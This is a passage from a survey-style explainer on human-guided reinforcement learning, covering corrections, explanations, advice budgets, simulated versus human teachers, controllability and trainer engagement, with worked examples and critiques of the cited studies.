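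RECAP skips this calculation for corrections and labels every action an expert takes during an intervention as positive. The value function still labels the robot's actions before the takeover, so the model can learn from both the mistake and the recovery. Amin and colleagues say the rule is reasonable if experts always give good corrections. But if an expert fumbles, the model learns that fumbling is good, whereas in HIL-SERL the task's reward would count against the fumble.

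Amin and colleagues compared the final models with versions trained only on demonstrations for the task. Throughput is the number of successful completions per hour.

| Task | Attempts without corrections | Attempts with corrections | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Throughput up by 50% |
| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled |
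| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |

The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Practice alone improved how it folded T-shirts and shorts, a task it already did well but slowly. Amin and colleagues combined practice with corrections on the other three tasks and didn't train a version without corrections for any of them. Larger gains on those tasks could therefore come from the corrections, the practice or having more room to improve.

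In a further experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position that often led the earlier model to get it wrong. After two rounds of training, it succeeded 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues write that it learned this without any intervention data, but their appendix lists 280 and 378 correction episodes for the same experiment. The result shows that the method can remove a specific fault, but it isn't good evidence that corrections were unnecessary.

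The researchers see corrections as a way to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself. Taking over disrupts the robot's motion, and even experts do it with varying quality. They also can't easily correct subtle faults, such as moving slightly too slowly. In the T-shirts and shorts task, the robot became nearly as fast as the expert, which made useful corrections hard to give.

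Other groups use interventions to refine models of this kind. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes one method that uses them to steer a model away from unsatisfactory motions, and another, for long tasks, that learns recovery directly from human corrections. Its main objection to such systems is that reinforcement learning still has to cover the whole task, including parts the robot could handle another way. Dividing the task would let the person and the robot concentrate on the difficult part, such as when two pieces make contact.

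## Explanations of why an action is right or wrong

A correction gives the agent a better action but not the reason it is better. To act well in new situations, the agent also needs to learn which features of the original situation justified the action. If several features fit the teacher's signals equally well, the agent may generalise from the wrong one.

Suppose the right exit at each of the ten junctions has a green lamp and is 2 metres wider than the others. The agent predicts the teacher's approval with a weighted sum, as in TAMER. For the right exit, the lamp feature is 1 and the width feature is 2. Both weights start at zero, and each update changes them in proportion to the features, so the weight on width grows twice as fast. The prediction reaches the correct value of 1 when the weights are 0.2 for the lamp and 0.4 for width, because 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. The error is then zero,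 so more approval at junctions like these doesn't change the weights.

At an eleventh junction, the lamp hangs over a narrow exit, and another exit is wide. The agent predicts 0.2 for the exit with the lamp and 0.8 for the wide one, so it takes the wide one. If the teacher had approved of earlier choices because of the lamp, this choice is wrong, even though the agent's predictions in training were perfect. The teacher could correct the agent at this junction if she is still watching. She could also have told it earlier that the lamp was her reason, and it could then have ignored width from the start.

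### Explanation-based learning

In the 1980s, researchers built programs that worked out such reasons for themselves. This approach, explanation-based learning, relied on a *domain theory*, a set of facts and rules from which the program could prove why an example turned out as it did. Suppose a chess player loses his queen because a knight attacks his king and queen at once and he has to save the king. A program that knows the rules of chess can derive the loss from the positions of a few pieces. The pawns on the far side of the board play no part in the proof, so the program can ignore them and learn a general lesson about knights from one game. A program that learned only from labelled positions would need many examples to learn that those pawns were irrelevant.

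The method depended on the theory being complete and correct. If a rule was missing, the program might find no proof, and if a rule was wrong, it could draw the wrong lesson. Even a complete theory could take too much computation to use. The rules of chess determine in principle whether an opening move is good, but no program can follow every line of play to the end. The program also had to check each lesson against each new situation, and with enough lessons the checking could take more time than the lessons saved.

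Later reinforcement learners got the explanation from a teacher, so they did not need a domain theory. Someone still had to connect that explanation to what the agent could perceive, as with the written rules that Maclin and Shavlik compiled into a neural network.

### Marking what mattered on the screen

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) describes EXPAND, a method in which the teacher judges an action and explains her judgement by marking the parts of the screen that justify it. If a car was right to brake, for example, she might draw a box around the stop sign. This takes no more knowledge of driving than judging the braking does.

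The agent is a deep Q-learner that also receives the game's own reward. At regular intervals, the program replays a recent run, and the teacher labels actions as good or bad. A "good" label means that the action should have the highest value in that state, so training reduces any gap between its value and the highest one. If the network values braking at 1.0 and accelerating at 1.3, a "good" label for braking gives a loss of 0.3. A "bad" label has an effect only if the action has the highest value, in which case training pushes that value at least 0.05 below the next best. Like Advise, this method treats a label as a judgment of whether the action is the best one, regardless of what the agent usually does.

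The program then makes five copies of the screen and blurs everything outside the boxes, by a different amount in each copy. (The printed formula blurs the inside of the boxes instead, which contradicts the text and is presumably a mistake.) The program applies the teacher's label to the copies as well as the original, and penalises any difference between the action values for the original and those for a copy. If braking is worth 1.0 on the original screen but 0.6 on a copy with blurred trees, the network must have been relying on the trees, and training pulls the two values together. Guan and colleagues chose blurring because blacking out a region could add false information. For example, a black square marks a destination in one of their games.

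The researchers tested EXPAND on a small taxi game and four Atari games: *Pong*, *Asterix*, the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge* and a shortened version of the racing game *Enduro*. In the taxi game, several passengers started in random places, and the agent had to deliver the right one. The teacher was a program that took its labels from agents that had already learned the games, and its boxes from hand-written code that picked out objects such as the ball and paddles in *Pong*.

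The most informative comparison is with an agent that received the same kind of labels without boxes. EXPAND did much better in every game except *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the two performed equally well. In the taxi game and *Pong*, it came close to the best possible play with 35% less experience than agents trained without boxes, which meant it also needed correspondingly fewer labels, because the program asked for labels at fixed intervals.

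Guan and colleagues also tried other ways of using the boxes, and ways of altering the screen without them:

| Method | Result compared with labels alone |
|---|---|
| Blur everything outside the boxes (EXPAND) | Better in four games, level in one |
| Learn to predict the boxes, then hide the rest of the screen | Better in *Pong*, worse in more complex games |
| Penalise the network when its own attention doesn't match the boxes | No usable policy in any game |
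| Blur or crop the screen without using the boxes | No better, and worse in some games |

The last row suggests that EXPAND's gain came from the information in the boxes and not just from the extra images. The second and third rows show that the same information can be useless or harmful if the algorithm uses it differently.

Three graduate students then trained agents on *Enduro*, with at most 30 minutes of interaction per agent. They gave an average of 2,405 labels without boxes, or 2,026 with boxes. Both averages come to more than one label a second, so they probably count every frame that a signal covered. The agents whose trainers also gave boxes did significantly better for the same amount of human time. Giving boxes took little effort partly because another program detected and tracked the cars and lanes, so the trainers only had to remove the irrelevant ones. Without such a program,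 they would have had to draw the boxes themselves.

Guan and colleagues didn't test wrong boxes. A wrong box could do more harm than a missing one, because EXPAND treats everything outside the boxes as irrelevant. If a teacher forgot to mark the ball in *Pong*, the penalty would train the network to give the same values whether or not it could see the ball clearly. Only the game's reward and the teacher's other labels would counteract this.

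### Spoken explanations

People can explain a game aloud without a special interface, but the agent has to extract something useful from what they say. In *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) recorded five people explaining *Super Mario Bros.* to an imaginary beginner. Nobody gave a number for a distance or speed, but many gave reasons, such as "Jump on an enemy so you do not lose a life."

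The researchers wanted to turn these explanations into the object-based advice described earlier, which links an action to a type of object. They first had to separate advice from warnings, so they used a sentiment analysis program trained on film reviews to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. They counted positive and neutral sentences as advice, and negative ones as warnings.

The program classified about 86% of the positive and neutral sentences correctly, but only 47% of the sentences it called negative were warnings. The researchers then asked for one recommended action per object. Only four of the 44 sentences in these answers were warnings, and 84% of the program's negative classifications were wrong. With a further step to catch such errors, the filter was about 85% accurate overall.

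Krening and colleagues traced some of the errors to the reasons people gave. The phrase "so you do not lose a life" sounds negative, even though the sentence containing it recommends an action. Including the reason made the sentence harder to classify, and the agent didn't use the reason anyway, because it kept only the object and the action. The method thus learns from advice that it extracts from explanations. The researchers suggested that a future agent might turn the reasons into rewards, for example by treating the loss of a life as a punishment.

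A misclassified sentence can reverse the agent's behaviour. At first, each piece of advice adds 2,000 to the value of an action and each warning subtracts 2,000, far more than any reward in the game. Suppose Mario is near a coin and an enemy. The teacher has advised moving right for coins and jumping right for enemies, and has warned against moving left for coins and walking right into enemies. The second row shows what happens if the filter misclassifies the advice about jumping as a warning.

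| Filter's reading of "jump right for enemies" | Jump right | Walk right | Move left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2,000 | 0 | −2,000 |
| Warning | −2,000 | 0 | −2,000 |

In the second case, Mario walks into the enemy. The mistake is temporary, because the agent follows advice only a set number of times in each situation (25 in the researchers' example).

However, the researchers trained the agents on a written survey, in which participants chose an action for each object from a list, rather than on speech. The results show that an agent can benefit from such answers and that a filter can sort most spoken sentences, but they don't show how the filter's mistakes would affect an agent. Speech may still be easier for a novice. The participant with the least experience of video games described an action correctly in words, then named the wrong key for it.

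A teacher can give a few sentences of advice before training with very little effort, but may want to add to them later. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) describes a method for verbal instruction in which new advice can overwrite old advice that contradicts it.

### Inferring rewards from comments

Comments can also reveal what the teacher wants. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. An object's colour determined whether it was worth collecting or avoiding, and its shape determined how much it was worth. Only the other player, the teacher, could see these values. After each of ten rounds, the teacher could type anything.

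The researchers sorted the teachers' comments into three types. Evaluative comments ("Not a good move") appeared in 63% of rounds, and descriptive comments ("I think Yellow is bad") in 34%. Imperative comments, in which the teacher named something the learner should have done, appeared in 6%. Teachers tended to begin with descriptions and switch to praise as the learner improved. The descriptions are closest to explanations because they name the feature that matters.

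To learn from a comment, the program extracts a sentiment score and a list of features f that the comment refers to. It then looks for weights w, the value of each feature to the teacher, such that

sentiment ≈ f · w

The features for an evaluative comment are those of the objects the robot has just collected. For an imperative comment, they are the features of the objects the teacher pointed to, and for a descriptive comment, they are the features the teacher named.

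The difference matters when features occur together. Suppose the robot has collected one pink and one yellow object, and treat each colour as a single feature. "Not a good move" has a sentiment of −10, which the program has to attribute to both colours. With the researchers' settings, the estimated value of each colour falls from 0 to −9.6, even if pink is good. "I think Yellow is bad" has a sentiment of −16, and it lowers yellow's estimated value to −15.7 and leaves pink's at 0.

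Sumers and colleagues tested three learning programs with 148 new participants as teachers. The *literal* program worked as just described. The *pragmatic* one added two assumptions about how people talk. It treated a bare mention, such as "pink circles", as praise, and it lowered the value of any feature the teacher didn't mention. The third was a neural network trained on the earlier conversations to predict the teacher's values directly. The table gives average scores over ten rounds as a percentage of the highest possible score.

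| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Literal program | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic program | 42.8 |
| Human | 44.3 |

The human learners had a small advantage because they could see their score after each round. In a separate test with stored comments, the pragmatic program scored 58.2 when it learned only from descriptions and 50.4 when it learned only from evaluations. The literal program scored 40.6 with descriptions and 38.7 with evaluations. Descriptions therefore helped much more when the program also drew conclusions from what the teacher left unsaid.

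People wrote all the comments, sending roughly one message per round. Some teachers misunderstood the task or wrote irrelevant messages, and the researchers left these in the data but didn't measure their effect. Under the settings used, a mistake would have a large effect. If a teacher wrongly praised yellow with a sentiment of 13 and then criticised it with −16, the estimate would end up at about −1.5, so the second comment would do little more than cancel the first. The neural network also misinterpreted some correct comments. It failed on descriptions of what was bad, which were rare in its training data.

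The task was simple in that each round was a single choice among 124 combinations of objects. The program had to learn what the teacher valued, but not a long sequence of actions. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) describes a different approach in later work, in which models revise their answers in response to written feedback and then train on the revisions.

### Predicting the explanation

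An agent can learn from explanations without being programmed to interpret them. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents to predict the explanations they received.

The agent stood in a room with four objects and earned a reward for choosing the odd one out. One object might be the only green one, while its shape and texture each matched those of another object. The agent had to compare all four to find the one with a unique feature. A program gave the agent two kinds of explanation. It described the relevant properties of each object the agent faced, and after a choice, it named the features that made the choice right or wrong.

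The agent's network turns what the agent sees and remembers into an internal summary. One output uses this summary to choose actions, and another uses it to predict the explanation word by word. To predict that an object is wrong because other objects share its shape, the network has to include the other objects' shapes in the summary, where the output that chooses actions can also use them. The agent isn't told how the explanation relates to its choice, and it doesn't need explanations after training.

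| Task | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, in two dimensions | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, in three dimensions | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Experiments, easy version | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Experiments, hard version | 90.5% | 24.6% |

In the last two tasks, the agent had to find out whether colour, shape or texture mattered in each episode. It had three trials with a "magic wand" that could change one property of an object, then a final trial, worth ten times as much, without the wand. Agents without explanations did no better than choosing among the four objects at random.

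Another experiment reproduced the problem of the lamp and the wide exit. During training, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn full reward by using any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Some agents had received no explanations, while others had received explanations that mentioned only one feature. The table shows how often agents chose the object that was unique in each feature.

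| Feature | Without explanations | With explanations naming that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

Without explanations, the agents favoured colour, the easiest feature to detect. With the same training reward, explanations made them use whichever of the three features the researchers had picked. Reward alone could not have done this here, because it did not distinguish between the features.

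The same result shows how a wrong explanation could do harm. If a teacher wanted the agent to go by shape but consistently mentioned colour, the agent would probably learn to go by colour. Lampinen and colleagues tested only random errors. Agents given explanations drawn at random from other rooms did about as well as agents given none. Explanations that fitted the room but did not depend on what the agent was doing still helped in the basic task, though agents learned much more slowly. They did not help in the tasks with the wand.

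Giving the explanations to the agent as an extra input, instead of having it predict them, did not help. Combining the two reduced the benefit of prediction, probably because the agent could copy the input to the output. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2022) reports nearly the opposite for advice. Predicting the advice improved slightly on ordinary reinforcement learning but did not speed up learning in difficult tasks, while supplying it as an input worked better. This difference may arise because advice about what to do next helps the agent choose its current action, whereas an explanation of a finished choice helps only if it changes how the agent interprets later ones.

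Explanations also made no difference when only the easy features, position and colour, ever mattered. Lampinen and colleagues mention an earlier study by Tulli and others (2020) that found no benefit from explanations in a simple task, perhaps because the explanations did not refer to the task's underlying structure.

A program wrote every explanation, so the effort required of a human teacher is unknown. The program could do this because it had access to the correct answer and the agent's every move. The agents began with no knowledge of language and needed many repetitions of similar sentences, while a person can often learn from one. Lampinen and colleagues suggested that where no program can supply the reasons, people could annotate recordings of the agent's behaviour. They also suggested that agents trained on explanations across many tasks might learn to use new ones more quickly.

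## Comparing kinds of human input: speed, teacher effort and control

Most of the experiments so far compared one kind of teaching with learning from reward alone. Their results can't be ranked against each other, because the tasks, the learners and the amount of teaching all differed. A direct comparison has to hold something fixed, such as the agent's steps in the environment, the number of signals or the teacher's time, and which method does best can depend on this choice.

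### Judging an action or naming one

Bignold and colleagues compared evaluative feedback with what they call informative advice, in which the person names the agent's next action. Twenty university students with no experience of machine learning trained agents on Mountain Car, ten with each kind of input. They first heard how to solve the task. At every step, they had half a second to press one of two keys or do nothing. For one group, the keys meant "agree", which added 1 to the agent's reward, and "disagree", which subtracted 1. For the other, they meant "left" and "right", and the agent always took the action named. Participants stopped when they thought the agent had learned or when they got tired, so the experiment did not fix the total amount of teaching.

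| Measure | People naming actions, compared with people judging them | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with advice | More than twice as many | 0.037 |
| Share of steps with advice | Almost twice as high | 0.110 |
| Accuracy of the advice | Almost twice as high | below 0.001 |
| How well the agent seemed to follow advice | Better | 0.115 |

The researchers counted p-values up to 0.1146, the unrounded value in the last row, as significant because the groups were small. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the first and third differences are significant. Participants also gave advice in only about nine steps on average, so there was little behaviour to compare.

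The difference in accuracy is much clearer. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so if one group was almost twice as accurate as the other, the people judging actions were right little more than half the time at best. Although they knew the solution, they could have done about as well by guessing.

Bignold and colleagues suspect that slow reactions caused the difference. The best policy in Mountain Car is to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving, so "left" is usually still correct one step later. But a late "disagree" applies to a different action, because an untrained agent chooses almost at random. Consistent with this, people naming actions made most of their mistakes near the middle of the track, where the best action changes. In the ten-junction task, where the right exit at one junction is unrelated to the right exit at the next, a late recommendation would be as misleading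 as a late judgement. The advantage of naming actions may therefore be smaller in tasks where the right action changes often.

The experiment did not compare how well the agents learned. Bignold and colleagues instead cite a comparison by Griffith and colleagues as evidence that agents learn faster from informative advice. But that comparison tested different ways of using evaluative feedback. Every method in it, including Advise, learned from the same "right" and "wrong" labels, so it can't show that agents learn faster when people name actions.

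Guidance lies between the two, because it narrows the options without choosing one. A roboticist trained a small humanoid robot, a Nao, to sort objects into two cups, three times with reward alone and three times with reward and guidance. In a version of the task with 360 states, guidance reduced the average number of actions by 39%, from 135 to 82. Each action took longer, probably because the robot paused for guidance, so training time fell by only 22%, from 18 minutes to 14. In a version with 6,480 states, both measures fell by about 45%. These results are for an expert trainer, who had built the system.

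### Three ways to teach one robot

In another experiment with a Nao, 31 people used three teaching methods for ten minutes each, in varying order. Battery-powered toy bugs wandered around a table. The robot had to pick up a bug that was directly in front of it, sweep in one that was off to the side, and otherwise wait. The methods were:

- *reward and guidance*, given by clicking on a screen
- *physical demonstration*, in which the person moved the robot's arms and a program linked the movements into a network of behaviours
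- *labels and corrections*, in which the robot asked what to do when it was unsure and the person could correct its last choice

Participants taught picking up and sweeping most accurately with labels and corrections, and next best with reward and guidance. Nobody managed to teach sweeping by physical demonstration.

The ten-minute limit put reward and guidance at a disadvantage. The program divided the robot's view into 100 areas, so with three actions the robot had 300 values to learn. A sweep took five seconds and a pick-up nine, so there was time for at most 120 sweeps. Even the best participant's robot learned the right action in only about 22% of the areas.

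The researchers, who knew how the methods worked, could teach the task within ten minutes by any of the three. With physical demonstration, they needed only two demonstrations and less than a minute. Participants, however, got their worst results on the two active skills with this method, so a ranking based on expert trainers would have been misleading.

The choice of accuracy measure also affects the ranking. Waiting was correct in 77.1% of states, so a robot that had learned only to wait scored 77.1% without ever catching a bug. By this measure, some of the failures with physical demonstration look like successes.

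The systems compared also differed in more than the kind of input they used. The reward learner received a less detailed representation of the table than the learner that used labels, and the demonstration method depended on conditions that a programmer had written in advance.

### Spending a fixed budget of advice

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, fixed the number of signals instead and varied when the teacher gave them. The teacher was a trained agent, which told a student agent what action to take. It could do this 1,000 times in *Pac-Man*, or for about half the steps of one well-played game, and 100 times in Mountain Car. They tried four schedules:

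- *Early advising* uses up the budget on the student's first steps.
- *Importance advising* saves it for states where the choice of action matters.
- *Mistake correcting* requires the student to announce its next action, and the teacher responds only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
- *Predictive advising* does the same, but the teacher predicts the student's action from its past behaviour.

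The importance of a state is the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest action values there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose the teacher values going left at 210 and going right at 205 in an empty corridor. Beside a ghost, the values are 400 and 50. Importance is the difference between the two values, so it is 5 in the corridor and 350 beside the ghost. With a threshold of 200, the teacher gives advice only beside the ghost.

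In *Pac-Man*, the results depended on how the student described the game. With 16 simple features, all four schedules sped up learning, and mistake correcting and predictive advising worked best. With seven carefully designed features, which eventually allow better play, early advising made no significant difference, but the other three schedules still helped, mistake correcting most of all. The gains were smaller in Mountain Car, where predictive advising lost its advantage because the teacher predicted the student's actions correctly only about half the time, compared with around 80% or more in most of the *Pac-Man* tests.

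Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher and student and reported the best, which favours the three schedules that use a threshold. Still, the results show that timing matters for advice about single actions. Maclin and Shavlik had found that the timing of a written rule made little difference in the long run, perhaps because a rule stays in the network and applies whenever its conditions hold.

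Mistake correcting does best if teaching effort is measured by the number of signals, but a human teacher would also have to watch for mistakes. With the seven features, the best version of mistake correcting spread its advice over 100 games of up to 2,000 steps. The table shows what this would mean for a person who needs half a second per step, as in Bignold and colleagues' experiment.

| | Early advising | Mistake correcting |
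|---|---|---|
| Effect on learning | No significant gain | Fastest learning |
| Pieces of advice | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Steps watched | 1,000 | up to 200,000 |
| Time spent watching | about 8 minutes | up to 28 hours |

Mistake correcting is better than early advising when the teacher can give only a limited number of signals, but not when the teacher can watch for only a limited time. If both teachers could watch only the first 1,000 steps, the early adviser would name the right action at every step, and the mistake-correcting teacher would name it only when the student was about to do something else. The student would take the same actions in both cases. With an importance threshold, the mistake-correcting teacher would even leave some mistakes uncorrected.

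Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, extended the work to a small battle in the strategy game *StarCraft*, with a limit of 50 pieces of advice. The student controls a soldier who can shoot from a distance and must kill a stronger enemy from behind a barrier. With a good teacher, every schedule beat learning alone, and mistake correcting again did best. With a poor teacher, the order was similar, except that advising at regular intervals did significantly worse than before. They also tried measuring importance by how much the action values vary around their average, but this made no significant difference.

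These teachers could calculate a state's importance because they had learned its action values. A person would have to judge it by eye, and none of these experiments tested how well people do this.

### Where simulated teachers mislead

In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2018) used a simulated teacher to compare four of the methods from Knox and Stone's list. Like Griffith and colleagues, they set how often the teacher responded and how often it was right. The teacher named the action it considered best, but only Q augmentation could also use the teacher's action values. Each method trained for 30,000 episodes in a small version of *Pac-Man* and 2,000 in a pole-balancing task.

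| Task | Steps with a response | Responses that are right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pac-Man* | 100% | 55% | Action biasing and control sharing beat plain Q-learning; reward shaping and Q augmentation only matched it |
| *Pac-Man* | 1% | 80% | Very little difference between methods |
| Pole balancing | 1% | 80% | All four learned faster than Q-learning |
| Pole balancing | 100% | 50% | All four did badly, and control sharing never settled on a policy |
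| Pole balancing | 100% | 51% | Reward shaping slightly better than Q-learning |

Reward shaping was useful even when the teacher was right only 51% of the time. Over 10,000 responses, that accuracy gives 200 more right answers than wrong ones. A method that accumulates signals in its rewards or values can benefit from this surplus, but a method that acts on each signal directly also acts on each mistake. Yu and colleagues found that action biasing and control sharing did far worse than the other two methods when errors were common, which reverses Knox and Stone's ranking.

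As with Advise, errors average out only if they are independent. In Bignold and colleagues' experiment, errors were not independent because mistakes in naming actions were concentrated in one part of the track. The participants also responded more often in states that the car reached only after it had learned to drive well, while a simulated teacher responds at the same rate everywhere.

Even simulations of the same game can give opposite results. In *Pac-Man* with a teacher who was right 55% of the time, Griffith and colleagues found that control sharing did much worse than learning without the teacher, while Yu and colleagues found that it helped. Yu's agents trained for 100 times as many episodes, and the two studies also weighted the teacher's input differently. A ranking from a simulation therefore applies only to the settings used.

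Yu and colleagues also had ten volunteers train agents five times each. By default, a volunteer gave input for about 1% of the training, mostly near the beginning. The volunteers' agents did better in *Pac-Man* than those with a simulated teacher on the same schedule. As in Cederborg and colleagues' experiment, this was because the simulated teacher had only one winning strategy. For example, it seldom suggested moving towards the ghost, while people sometimes did so to reach food sooner. The two studies are good evidence that a simulated teacher can be worse than a person, although both used small versions of *Pac-Man*.

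In pole balancing, the results with a simulated teacher were probably too optimistic. That teacher greatly sped up learning by responding at 1% of steps and being right 80% of the time, but with human teachers the four methods were only slightly better than Q-learning. The researchers attribute this to mental strain and the resulting errors. They had already made the task easier by letting people slow the game down and having the program repeat their last signal until they changed it.

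The usual simulated teacher leaves out several other human traits:

- *Delay.* Several people teaching the robot to catch bugs gave corrections too late, so the program attached them to the wrong situation.
- *Fatigue.* Each run in Yu's experiment took a volunteer 1 to 1.5 hours, while a simulated teacher never tires.
- *Changing standards.* Some people using reward and guidance saw no improvement, so they stopped giving rewards or tried a different way of rewarding the robot. The dog experiment described earlier showed that people also judge the same action differently depending on what the agent did before.
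- *Misunderstanding.* Three people gave the robot too few examples to make any confident prediction, because they didn't know how many it needed.

A simulated teacher also can't usually express doubt. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, describe advice by three numbers that add up to 1: belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u. Their program converts these into a probability that an action is good,

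P = b + a u

where a is the probability in the absence of any advice. With four possible moves, a is 0.25. An adviser with a belief of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.7. One who has no idea has an uncertainty of 1, which leaves the probability at 0.25. To spare the adviser from estimating u, the method can derive it from her distance to the place she is advising about. Dagenais and David tested the method with both simulated and human advisers, and report that even uncertain advice improved learning.

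Simulated teachers are useful for testing how an algorithm responds to a known error rate, which researchers can't set in a human. They are much weaker evidence about which kind of input people should give, because the differences between kinds depend heavily on delay, effort and misunderstanding. Bignold and colleagues planned to base simulated teachers on their participants' behaviour, which would narrow this gap, although those teachers would still reflect only one task and twenty people.

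### Choosing and changing what the agent does

Researchers have measured controllability far less often than speed. A direct test would ask people to teach the same agent different behaviours, change the target later or remove an unwanted habit. The experiments described earlier provide some of this evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feedback can teach one robot several behaviours | Measured by MacGlashan and colleagues: five behaviours, one expert trainer |
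| Demonstrations can convey different goals in the same task | Measured by Abbeel and Ng: five driving styles, demonstrated by a researcher |
| Explanations can determine which feature an agent relies on | Measured by Lampinen and colleagues: three features, with a program as the teacher |
| Corrections can remove a specific fault | Measured by Amin and colleagues: one fault in folding T-shirts, with experts correcting |
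| An adviser can change a robot's route and change it back | Demonstrated by Papudesi and Huber with two instructions in a simulation |
| A TAMER trainer can change her mind about the goal | Follows from the design, but the Tetris and Mountain Car experiments did not test it |

The successes in the first four rows came from experts or a program, so the robot with the toy bugs is a better guide to what other people can do. With physical demonstration, almost every participant taught it some unintended habit, and many did so repeatedly. For example, the robot might try to pick up a bug after every sweep, even with nothing in front of it. These habits usually arose when a bug wandered into view at the wrong moment and the program treated that as a condition for the next movement. People could add more demonstrations or delete everything and start again. Many started again several times, but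 none of them ended up with a robot that swept correctly.

A teacher can also leave an agent with an unwanted habit. In *StarCraft*, the student lost 0.3 points per step, so it lost 300 points if it wandered for a full 1,000 steps. It lost about 15 if it walked straight to its death, and earned about 20 for a perfect win. Students with the poor teacher learned to die quickly. They outscored their teacher, but Taylor and colleagues point out that finding this solution made the winning strategy much harder to learn. The teacher could give only 50 pieces of advice, so it also had little opportunity to intervene once the habit had formed.

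Making an agent robust to bad teaching can reduce the teacher's control. Yu and colleagues built an agent that switches to whichever of the four methods earns the most reward from the task. They then added ordinary Q-learning as a fifth option and, after 200 episodes, made the other four give wrong guidance. The agent soon adapted. This is useful if the guidance is wrong. But if the teacher had changed her mind about what she wanted, the task's reward would stay the same and the agent would have the same reason to abandon her guidance.

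Following an instruction once is also different from learning it. In Bignold and colleagues' experiment, people who named actions tended to rate the agent as better at following advice, and it did take every action they named. But each instruction applied only to the step at which it was given. Bignold and colleagues note that this limits the harm from a wrong instruction, but it also limits the lasting effect of a right one. They contrast this approach with a method that stores advice as rules and applies them to similar states. Mistakes spread further with that method, so the agent gradually relies less on old advice unless the person gives new advice.

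To change a behaviour, a person first has to know what the agent has learned. The people who taught the robot to catch bugs often didn't know this. After each session, they rated how well the robot had learned the task, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the share of states in which it chose the right action. A correlation of 1 would mean that the ratings rose in exact proportion to accuracy.

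| Teaching method | Correlation between rating and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Labels and corrections | 0.39 |
| Reward and guidance | 0.16 |
| Physical demonstration | −0.35 |

The negative figure is partly due to the accuracy measure, which rewarded a robot for waiting even though participants wanted it to catch bugs. Even the highest figure is weak. In written comments, participants most often asked to know more about what the robot was sensing and what it had understood, and to communicate with it more naturally, especially by speech. The researchers suggested showing teachers a picture of the robot's current policy during training, but they did not test this.

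## Why these methods stayed a small field

When Zhang and colleagues surveyed human guidance for deep reinforcement learning in 2019, demonstration was still the most common form. Live approval, written advice and explanations had worked in experiments for years without becoming a standard part of training. Five explanations seem plausible: live teaching takes too much attention, every task needs a new interface, the early gains fade, simulated experience is easy to generate, and the tests were too small to convince anyone else. No experiment can show why a field stayed small, but researchers have measured some of the facts these explanations depend on.

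### Holding a trainer's attention

The best-supported claim is that trainers soon give less feedback. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes the first large study of TAMER, in which 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam had up to 15 minutes each to train an agent to play a version of *Super Mario Bros.* Among the 498 visitors with usable data, feedback rose at first and then fell steeply.

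The theory behind COACH predicts the same decline as an agent improves, so the decline doesn't prove that people were bored. The scores of the museum trainers' agents dropped, but not simply because the trainers had lost interest. Teaching Mario to run right and finish the level was easy and earned 100 points. Trainers then moved on to more complex behaviour, such as picking up mushrooms, which earned nothing.

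In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues also tried to keep trainers involved by showing them more about the agent. Over seven days, 51 people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris as often as they liked. One group used the ordinary screen, another also saw a bar chart of the lines the agent had cleared in each game, and a third saw a chart of how uncertain the agent was about each placement.

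The program measured uncertainty by comparing the current board with the three most similar boards on which the trainer had already given feedback. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the distances to those boards, starting with the closest, then

U = 0.55d₁ + 0.3d₂ + 0.15d₃

Suppose the distances are 10, 20 and 30, so U is 16. Once the trainer presses a key, the current board counts as a board with feedback, so the distances become 0, 10 and 20, and U falls to 6. U falls by the same amount whether her judgement was right or wrong.

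| Measure | Chart of lines cleared | Chart of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent training, compared with the ordinary screen | 2.2 times more | 1.3 times more |
| Key presses, compared with the ordinary screen | 1.7 times more | 3.9 times more |
| Lines cleared per game after training (926.5 with the ordinary screen) | 1,241.8 | 645.1 |

Both charts led people to train for longer and give more feedback. The differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that either chart changed how well the agents played. Still, the group that gave the most feedback had the worst agents, and the researchers suspected that its members were pressing keys to shrink the bar. To test this, they took the records of the group with the ordinary screen and added random praise or criticism to steps where the trainer had been silent. Adding it to 25% of those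 steps brought the agents' final performance and average uncertainty close to those of the group with the uncertainty chart.

An earlier attempt to get more feedback had a similar result. *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues) describes an agent that chose actions it rated as worse whenever feedback became rare. Its trainers gave more feedback than trainers of ordinary TAMER agents, but the agent performed worse.

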